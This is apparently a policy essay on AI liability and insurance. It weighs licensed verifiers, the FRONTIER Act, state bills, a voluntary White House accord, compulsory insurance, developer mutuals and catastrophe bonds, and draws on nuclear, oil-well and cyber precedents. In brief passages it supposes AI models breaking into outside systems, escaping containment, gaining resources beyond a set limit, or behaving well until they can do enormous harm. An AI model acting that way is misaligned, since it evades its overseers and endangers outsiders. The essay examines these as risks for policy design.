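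The state could also assign IVOs to developers at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into, as the Gujarat researchers did. This would take almost no knowledge of AI. IVOs could still compete for licences, but developers could no longer reward them for better or quicker methods, which is the competition Hadfield and Ball want. Random assignment would also remove IVOs' reason to be lenient without giving them a strong reason to be thorough. Weil would give the job to insurers because they lose their own money when they are wrong.

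### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the closest thing to a federal version of the IVO model. It would require developers to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harm to outsiders counts in full, as do risks from models the developer uses only internally. None of the commercial certificates discussed earlier requires as much.

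The bill has two levels of outside checking. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety plans. The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Those limits would stop the crudest abuses, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.

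The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether their safety plans are good enough, which is harder than judging whether the developers follow them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

Several provisions would make leniency riskier. An IVO must report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress an unfavourable report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO whose approved models turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to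 carry out. That exception gives IVOs a reason to record their doubts. The Under Secretary can also order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

But each developer would still pick its own IVO. The bill doesn't specify who pays, though it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources. It doesn't ban developers from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one after a harsh report. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, unless the victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would take the work otherwise, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small firm. A careless IVO could therefore lose its licence and reputation,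 but it would bear almost none of the outsiders' losses.

Congress could stop developers from choosing their own assessors without redesigning the bill. The Under Secretary would already collect fees from developers to run a register of them, and a similar fee could pay for IVOs that the government assigns. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would also report every year on threats to IVOs' independence and recommend changes.

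The bill's prospects this year look poor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a September committee session to amend it and wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan for outside reviews. But by mid-September no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the main committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI bill and said it might not come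 until 2027, according to an investment blog post, Mark (2026), *No AI regulation until next year*. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The states

California's SB 813 would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act in rewarding certification. It would have protected developers from lawsuits for harm if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited. Fathom backed the bill, which failed this session.

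A legal shield is attractive because it creates demand for certificates without relying on customers. But it also weakens the fear of lawsuits, so a shielded developer would keep the precautions the certificate required and have little financial reason to add others. Weil makes this objection and adds that a shield makes a lenient verifier even more valuable to its client.

Connecticut has gone furthest in practice. Its AI law, enacted this spring, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A similar bill in Ohio would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Weil's complaint applies to these arrangements too, since developers would typically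 choose and pay the IVOs.

The content of the rules matters as much as who pays. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

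### The White House accord

The arrangement that will produce results soonest is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It asks companies that train and deploy advanced models for four layers of protection:

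1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the American approach as self-regulatory.

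The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the first board review by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

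| | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | What happens to the verdict | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act, yearly audit** | The developer | The developer may, but not according to the result | The government gets a copy, and the developer publishes a redacted one | Referred to House committees in July |
| **FRONTIER Act, IVO** | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The bill doesn't specify | It goes straight to the government and can lead to a suspension | Same bill |
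| **California SB 813** | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | A pass would have shielded the developer from lawsuits | Failed |
| **Connecticut pilot** | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | A pass helps the developer in court | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| **White House accord** | Each company | Each company | It goes to a committee of the company's board | Companies must hire auditors by 31 December |

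The accord covers several of the dangers that customers ignore, such as models that break into other people's systems. Its enforcement is weak because the auditor has no licence to lose and reports to the client's own board. Brazil's dam rules at least sent the certifier's declaration to a public agency. If an auditor hired this month reaches an unwelcome conclusion, the company can choose another auditor next year, and the commitments the White House published in December don't require it to tell anyone why.

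## How could compulsory insurance make someone pay for outsiders' safety?

AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. These auditors may lose a client if they are too strict, but will probably lose nothing if they are too lenient. An insurer that has promised to pay a developer's victims, however, loses its own money if it mistakes a careless developer for a careful one, so it has a reason to want an honest assessment of the dangers to people who never bought the product.

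Car insurance already works this way. Drivers worry more about surviving a crash than about the pedestrian they might hit. But nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay when their clients run people over. Weil points out that the insurers therefore fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

For AI, the mechanism would have four steps:

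1. Courts hold a developer liable when its models harm outsiders.
2. The law requires the developer to carry a set amount of liability cover.
3. After an accident, the insurer pays the outsiders' claims up to that amount.
4. Because it may have to pay, the insurer examines the developer beforehand. It charges a careless one more, refuses to cover it, or makes precautions a condition of the policy.

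Compulsory insurance works only if companies are liable for the harm they do to outsiders, because a liability insurer pays only what its client legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised that group for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. If victims must prove negligence, an insurer can reduce its losses by hiring better lawyers instead of demanding better safeguards. Courts also tend to judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might prefer the industry's standards to stay low. He wants strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for AI catastrophes. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends strict liability, though only for some AI harms.

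Insurance could address dangers that commercial certificates miss. Weil's policies would cover all of a developer's operations, including tests of models that have no customers yet. Each policy would last a year, and the insurer would reassess the risk in response to a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights. The insurer could employ the same specialists as an IVO or contract the evaluation out. The specialists might run the same tests, but they would report to a company that has to pay if they are wrong.

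A premium also makes the developer pay before any disaster happens. Managers who expect to leave in three years may ignore a disaster that will probably come later or never, but they can't ignore this year's insurance bill.

### Why the law has to require it

Suppose the developer in the running example has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing the catastrophe that costs outsiders $1,000 billion. A court could reach only $20 billion of its assets, so without insurance it expects to lose 1% of that, or $200 million a year. A policy that paid victims $100 billion would cost $1 billion a year at a fair price, meaning one equal to the average yearly payout. The developer wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily, because it would be spending $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. Most of the premium would cover victims' losses that the developer could never have paid itself.

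Compulsion also helps the insurer. Trout notes that if insurance were optional, a client whose risk has fallen might cancel its policy, so the insurer would lose business by making its clients safer.

A simpler rule would require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. Some economic models even favour that rule when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, rather than how bad. But it adds no outside examiner. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. This is only an intuition, but it explains why he cares so much about who provides the insurance.

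For the same reason, he would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive can satisfy an insurance requirement on paper while leaving the risk with the same owners, and it is unlikely to overrule its parent. Google and Microsoft already use captives, and *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that they are changing the market for insuring physical risks.

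### The safeguard with $100 billion of cover

The safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.001, here from 1% to 0.9%. Suppose the law requires $100 billion of cover and, for simplicity, that victims can collect only from the insurer. Adopting the safeguard then lowers the developer's fair premium from $1 billion to $900 million. The developer saves $100 million by spending $50 million, so it buys the safeguard.

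Customers would still pay $1 million for their own protection, so the developer breaks even if its premium falls by only $49 million, which requires $49 billion of cover.

This assumes that the insurer can see the whole improvement. If it detects only half, the premium falls by $50 million and the developer gains $51 million from a $50 million safeguard. Even a short product delay could then make the safeguard unprofitable. If the insurer detects nothing, the developer gains only the customers' $1 million, less than the $21 million it gained without insurance, because the insurer now bears the loss that the developer used to face. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. In this version of the example, the insurer must detect more than a fifth of the improvement for insurance to strengthen the developer's incentive.

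Moral hazard is smaller if the insurer pays only after the developer's own money has run out, which Trout says is the arrangement Weil prefers. The table compares what the safeguard is then worth to the developer each year with its cost of $50 million.

| Share of the improvement the insurer detects | Victims collect only from the insurer | Developer's $20 billion goes first, then the insurer's $100 billion |
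|---|---|---|
| **All** | $101 million | $121 million |
| **Half** | $51 million | $71 million |
| **None** | $1 million | $21 million |

Under the second arrangement, the developer never has less incentive than it had without insurance, and the break-even cover is $29 billion instead of $49 billion.

Scholars disagree about how much insurers could detect. Weil would have insurers base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as computing power, safety evaluations and how widely a developer deploys its models. Insurers charge more when they are unsure, so a secretive developer would have a reason to disclose more. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell one AI company's technological risk from another's, and expect premiums to follow crude measures such as size and sector. If they are right, adding a safeguard would barely change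 a developer's premium.

Trout largely accepts this difficulty, but argues that even a crude premium rises with a company's scale and so would discourage developers from expanding too fast. Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Setting a condition takes less knowledge than setting a premium, because the insurer only needs to believe that the safeguard is worth having and check that it is in place. It doesn't need to know whether the safeguard cuts the risk by 0.001 or 0.002.

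Nobody has records of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate insurance premiums. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

Developers would also choose their own insurers, as they would their IVOs. Weil expects competition to produce accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. That works well when claims come every year. But an insurer that undercharges for a rare catastrophe will probably go many years without a claim. Meanwhile, it collects premiums, wins clients from stricter rivals and looks well managed.

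### When the insurer can't pay either

No one could buy $100 billion of cover today. Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide at most about $20 billion for one company. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover every storm, fire and lawsuit. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, the safeguard would be worth $41 million a year to the developer, still less than the safeguard costs.

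Raising the policy limit beyond what the insurer can pay wouldn't help, because the insurer would then be judgment-proof, like the developer it insures. An insurer with $10 billion of capital that sells a $100 billion policy can lose only $10 billion, so the safeguard reduces its average loss by just $10 million a year. It would have little reason to cut the premium by more than that, or to spend much on checking.

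Weil concedes that for extreme catastrophes, insurers "would have no more at stake than a paid auditor". His earlier Noema essay, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. He therefore aims compulsory cover at the insurable layer, the part of possible losses that private insurers have the capital to pay.

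For risk above the insurable layer, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure seems useful, since other experts could challenge a careless assessment before anyone is hurt. The threat of liability is less convincing, because an insurer may have no money left to pay damages after a catastrophe. Holding it liable beforehand would require someone to show that an estimate of a very rare event was false, and Weil thinks governments are badly placed to make that kind of technical judgment. His claim that the government need only set the amount of cover and check insurers' finances therefore holds for the insurable layer but not above it.

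Lawmakers face a difficult choice about how much cover to require. Weil says the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices. But requiring more cover than anyone sells would shut down careful developers along with reckless ones. Trout calls that outcome a pyrrhic victory and designs his proposal to avoid it.

### A specialist insurer

Trout begins with a requirement he thinks would fail. Lawmakers might require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and let insurers exclude whatever they like. Several insurers would probably compete for the business, charge a rough price and learn more as claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

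Trout's own version applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. It requires at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers may not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or biological, chemical and nuclear harms. Captive insurers don't count, and the insurer must have a strong rating for its ability to pay claims. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual price of 6–10% of the amount covered. He expects that none would sell much more than $500 million.

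Trout would solve that by encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its own clients own. If they didn't, the government could compel insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that offers cover the ordinary market won't. He expects the mutual to charge less and invest more in preventing losses. Either body would probably be the only seller of this cover, so a developer could not look for a more lenient insurer.

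In the example, $2 billion of cover adds only $2 million a year to the safeguard's value for a developer, so Trout's plan can't rely on the premium. The plan's main advantage is that a mutual can share costs among developers. If the $50 million pays for research that five similar developers can all use, each pays $10 million. Each already gains $21 million a year from lower risk, so all five come out ahead even before their premiums fall. No developer would fund the research alone, and each would like the others to pay, but the mutual can require a contribution from everyone it insures. This doesn't help with precautions that every developer must pay for separately, such as guarding its test systems or delaying a release.

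*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Dattani (2026) wrote with Trout and Rune Kvist and published on 22 September, makes the idea more specific. It proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The three argue that lawsuits alone won't do this, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong.

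*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes its model from the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Trout has explained elsewhere that fire suits the idea because when one owner builds in brick, the house next door is also less likely to burn, and an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gains from that too. All three authors have ties to AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist founded and which could gain business from compulsory insurance or a new mutual.

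But the Contributionship's members were also the likely victims, while a mutual of AI developers would have no outsiders among its owners. Its members would want to prevent losses they would have to share, but they would care much less about losses beyond the mutual's funds. They might also all prefer standards that don't delay their releases. Trout answers that no single member would control the board, which protects the mutual from one reckless developer but not from a preference that all members share.

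The mutual would also need antitrust protection, because it would bring competitors together to set common rules. According to Trout, the McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, although the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

### Making rivals pay

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers must cover the rest. He models this on the state funds that pay claims when an insurer fails.

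Suppose the developer with $20 billion has four rivals, each with $300 billion that a court could reach. After the $1,000 billion catastrophe, the developer loses everything and the rivals owe $245 billion each. Victims can now collect far more than any insurer could offer. But the developer still loses only $20 billion, so its incentive to buy the safeguard hasn't changed. The rivals have the new incentive, since each would gain $245 million a year on average if the developer adopted the safeguard. Any one of them could pay the entire $50 million on the developer's behalf and still profit.

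Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and signing agreements that provide for independent audits. He suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove doubts about such agreements. The plan depends on whether competitors who guard their secrets could see enough of each other's work and act on what they saw. Friedman's statute would make them share the cost without giving them a right to inspect each other's work.

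The size of each rival's share could also give it a reason to be careful, but Friedman's suggested formula bases the share on computing power, model size and AI revenue. These measure a developer's size, and the safeguard would change none of them. A formula that included audited precautions would do better, but it would need an assessor everyone trusted.

Letting the liable developer go bankrupt before its rivals have to pay keeps moral hazard low. Friedman hesitates to make this an absolute rule, because the failing company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous owner might buy its technology. He considers allowing exceptions and making the rescued developer repay its rivals over time. His scheme also depends on ordinary liability law, since rivals have little to fear if courts rarely find anyone liable.

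### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond collects the money for damage in advance, in case the payer goes bankrupt. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting these bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, to AI developers. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest every year. If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

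The bonds would provide little money at first. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand a 10–14% return because the risk is so uncertain. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would provide a total of $350–500 million. The essay suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds or investors became more confident.

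Even $5 billion of cover, split among the five developers, would give each only $1 billion. Investors charge five to seven times the loss they expect, so the safeguard could lower a developer's payments by $5–7 million a year, rather than the $1 million that a fair price would imply. But the developer needs another $29 million a year, on top of the $21 million it already counts, to justify the safeguard.

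| Design | Money behind it, for this developer | What it adds to the developer's yearly reason to buy the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Weil's compulsory insurance, at the commercial limit** | About $20 billion | $20 million |
| **Trout's minimum cover** | $2 billion | $2 million, plus any saving from shared research |
| **Friedman's shared liability** | Up to $980 billion from rivals | Nothing directly, but rivals together gain $980 million if it buys |
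| **Catastrophe bonds, in a mature market** | About $1 billion | $5–7 million |

These figures assume that whoever sets the price sees the whole improvement. For the bonds, AI Frontiers would use an independent index of each developer's safety, which it compares to credit ratings. That comparison is worrying because investors in mortgage securities relied on bad ratings before 2008, even though they also had money at stake.

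It is also hard to decide when the bonds should pay out. If payment depended on a court deciding who was responsible, investors and victims could wait years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to more resources than a set limit, would be quicker, but somebody would have to guess in advance what a catastrophe would look like. Investors would also lose money on the bonds at a bad time, because a disaster large enough to trigger them would probably sink AI companies' shares too. The same fall would shrink the assets of the rivals in Friedman's scheme just when they had to pay.

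### The last $900 billion

Even with $100 billion of insurance cover, nobody has a financial reason to prevent the last $900 billion of outsiders' losses. The developer would reject a safeguard that cost $150 million a year and cut the risk by the same 0.001, even though society would gain about $1 billion from it.

Governments could back some of this insurance. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Weil cites the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the US government shares the cost of very large attacks up to $100 billion a year, and notes that Congress could set a different cap for AI.

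A government guarantee compensates victims, but by itself it gives developers no reason to be careful. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes requiring every developer to buy the guarantee, for a fee that depends on the risk the developer poses. In the example, a fair fee for the last $900 billion would fall by $900 million a year if the developer adopted the safeguard, enough to pay for almost any worthwhile precaution. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own, and reward honest answers with a scoring method that favours answers more common than the group predicted. But the experts would have to distinguish a 1% yearly risk from a 0.9% one. If they couldn't, the fee would work as a tax on building frontier models, which might slow developers down without making any of them adopt the safeguard.

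For the uninsurable part, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, $9 billion in damages for each near miss would account for the $900 billion that nobody insures. A safeguard that reduced near misses and catastrophes by the same proportion would then save the developer another $900 million a year on average.

The calculation depends on near misses and catastrophes becoming less likely together. A developer might find it cheaper to eliminate or hide the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits than to reduce the larger danger. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also concedes that the method fails for risks that are unlikely to come with any warning.

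He doesn't think insurance has to solve this to be worthwhile, since tighter security, containment and monitoring prevent insurable losses as well as uninsurable ones. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would probably pay for more of those precautions than customers do, since it would have to pay strangers' claims. But it would stop when the next precaution cost more than the insurer expected it to save on its own $20 billion. A developer whose model behaved well until the one occasion when it could do enormous harm would pay a low premium and have no near misses for a court to punish.

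## Have insurers reduced catastrophic harm in practice, and will they cover AI?

Compulsory cover, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds all rely on somebody with money at stake to examine a developer closely and make it more careful. Insurers have covered other dangerous industries for decades, and the evidence that they reduce harm is better for small accidents than for disasters. The strongest study concerns oil and gas companies in Texas.

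### Oil and gas wells in Texas

Companies are supposed to plug wells they have finished with, because open wells can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 a well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Many Texas companies could not have paid that. Around 2000, four in five of the state's roughly 8,000 operators had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and the smallest fifth took in less than $27,000. An operator that small could close and leave others to deal with its open wells.

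A 2001 law required operators to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. The cover was a bond, in which a guarantor promises to pay if the operator doesn't. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price based on a company's safety record and its ability to meet environmental costs.

The state had assigned each operator a month for renewing its annual licence, and operators needed a bond from their first renewal after the rule took effect in March 2002. For a year, some operators therefore had to hold a bond while similar ones did not yet need one, and none could choose which group to be in. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used this timetable to compare the two groups.

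Many small operators left the industry instead of buying the insurance. The figures below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, where each year runs from March to February.

| Share of operators leaving the industry | 2001 | 2002, when the rule arrived | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All operators** | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| **Smallest fifth** | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
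| **Largest fifth** | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest 80% of companies also produced about 5% less once they had to hold a bond. Renewing a licence in other years did not measurably change their output. Some transferred wells to other companies in the two months before their deadline. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

Companies leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of the state's rules per lease fell by about 23%. Small drillers broke the water protection rules less often, while large drillers' behaviour hardly changed.

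These environmental results are a little less secure than the results on output because they come mainly from comparing the years before and after the rule. But they match what the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. The companies that could most easily have avoided paying for the damage they caused changed the most, and the worst of them went out of business.

The implications for AI are less clear. Abandoned wells, unlike AI catastrophes, are small and common problems, and Texas insurers could check years of an operator's past behavior. The companies that responded were tiny, while Alphabet and Microsoft are more like the largest fifth, which carried on as before. A $1,000 billion catastrophe could leave even the largest AI developer unable to pay, like a small driller, but it could leave the guarantor unable to pay too.

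Trout reviews studies of pollution insurance and finds that it seems to reduce harm from severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. It has only a weak effect on routine pollution, and insured companies sometimes pollute more. The finding on severe accidents is encouraging for anyone hoping to use insurance against rare events, though a leaking tank does far less harm than the disasters that worry Weil.

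### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent, since a reactor accident is rare, could cost more than insurers can pay, and would mostly harm people who live nearby. Most American utilities refused to enter the business at first because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to solve this. The Act requires reactor owners to carry insurance, caps the industry's liability, and makes owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

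The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for nuclear accidents. Each site must first buy the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors in the country split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme and a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay victims anything beyond that, and the Act doesn't specify a funding source.

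The shared layer resembles Friedman's plan for making AI developers pay for one another's catastrophes, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the owner of one reactor could cut the yearly chance of a $15.5 billion accident by 0.001.

| Who gains | Average saving per year |
|---|---|
| **The owner, on its own share of the industry's bill** | $158,000 |
| **The owners of the other 94 reactors** | About $14.9 million |
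| **The insurer of the site** | $500,000 |
| **Total** | About $15.5 million |

The owner counts only about 1% of the benefit, plus whatever the insurer passes on through a lower premium. Its charge for another owner's accident would be the same however well or badly it ran its own plant. It could also spread the charge over nearly seven years, because the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year.

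The pooling leaves nuclear operators with an incentive to prevent accidents, but one far smaller than the harm. A meltdown would destroy the owner's reactor, which is a powerful reason to prevent one, and *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) found that raising the shared charge strengthens owners' incentive to install safety systems. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) therefore goes too far in concluding that the pooling leaves operators no incentive to consider the cost of dangers particular to their own plants.

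The $500 million layer works differently. Its only seller, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is a pool of insurance companies with nuclear engineers on staff. It inspects each site and adds a surcharge for the weaker ones. Trout reports that these surcharges correlate with the government regulator's findings and with the industry's largely private safety index, so the price follows risk to some extent.

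ANI and its predecessors also seem to have judged the overall danger well from very little evidence. A 1981 analysis inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government study had estimated once in 20,000. The regulator's 1992 review of actual incidents showed that the insurers had been much closer. Insurers can therefore sometimes price a risk without a record of past disasters.

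American nuclear insurers have never had to pay for a real catastrophe. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost them about $71 million in claims and legal expenses over 24 years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They handled the claims well. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and the families sent back several thousand dollars.

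The 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public and required the Japanese government to step in. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American reactor owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

The amount that private insurers will risk has hardly changed either. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) offers at most $500 million of cover, about the same after inflation as in 1957, even though no accident has exhausted its cover in almost seventy years. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site, so it doesn't renew every year.

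Trout estimates that serious safety incidents at American reactors fell by more than a factor of ten, and he credits insurers with a good part of the decline. They may deserve that credit, but their contribution is hard to isolate because the government licenses every reactor, the industry also polices itself, and there is no group of uninsured reactors to compare. Sharing accident costs did not by itself produce the mutual oversight that Friedman hopes for. Congress added a shared layer of coverage in 1975, but Trout notes that reactor owners formed no effective self-policing body until after Three Mile Island.

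### Cars and the people they hit

The best-known success of regulation by insurance is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Trout describes how insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did and lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, and he counts the insurers' work among the causes. Better roads and seat belts must also have caused much of the decline.

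Crash tests and airbags mostly protect the people inside the car, whom carmakers already want to please. IIHS's ratings of how well a car avoids hitting pedestrians, which Weil cites, come closer to protecting outsiders. Insurers can't order a carmaker to fit better brakes, so the ratings still depend on buyers to influence carmakers, and buyers may reasonably take a good rating as a sign that the brakes are good in general.

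Insurance can also make driving more dangerous. Trout cites a study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out insurance. By contrast, drivers became 30% safer when they volunteered to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount.

Monitoring risk is worthwhile for car insurers because accidents happen every day. They quickly learn which drivers and cars cost them money, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can evaluate a new braking system using data from thousands of real crashes. Nobody could assess the risk of an AI model escaping this way, because there is no similar record of escapes.

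### The case for doubt, and cyber insurance

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, the leading sceptics, accept in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but dispute how often. One of their arguments is that competition discourages insurers from spending money on safety. If an insurer spends $5 million teaching its clients to prevent fires, a rival that spent nothing can offer those safer clients a cheaper policy and take them away. An insurer that expects this won't spend the money. According to Trout's summary of the wider literature, insurers also underprice risks to win clients, and encourage clients to tick boxes or hide information.

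Some liability insurers have made matters worse, because defeating claims can be cheaper than preventing accidents. Employment liability insurers, for example, have tended to coach employers more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating workers better.

Skeptics see cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches, as the clearest warning for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue against relying on liability or insurance to make AI safe. Their doubts about AI premiums come from cyber insurance, where premiums depended largely on a client's size and industry and did little to reward better security. After some breaches, lawyers supplied by the insurer kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This helped the client's legal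 defense but made the security flaw harder to fix.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Trout reports that they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on long yearly questionnaires. They have also agreed on certain precautions clients must take, such as installing software that detects intruders on individual computers. Laws that force companies to disclose breaches helped, because companies could hide less.

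He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Trout takes this as evidence that they price large attacks fairly well. By his own yardstick, though, insurers that pay out less than 40% have probably charged too much, and he acknowledges that most cyber policies have low limits or exclude catastrophes. An insurer can make a steady profit this way without knowing which clients are careless, which is the knowledge that matters for making AI developers safer.

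### When insurers make the effort

Trout explains these mixed results by arguing that insurers work to improve safety when they benefit from doing so, which depends on the client, the policy and the law. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Inspecting one enormous client costs less than inspecting a thousand small ones, and one large loss on such a policy can badly hurt an insurer's results for the year. Specialist insurers know more about the industry they cover, and even Abraham and Schwarcz agree that they can be effective.

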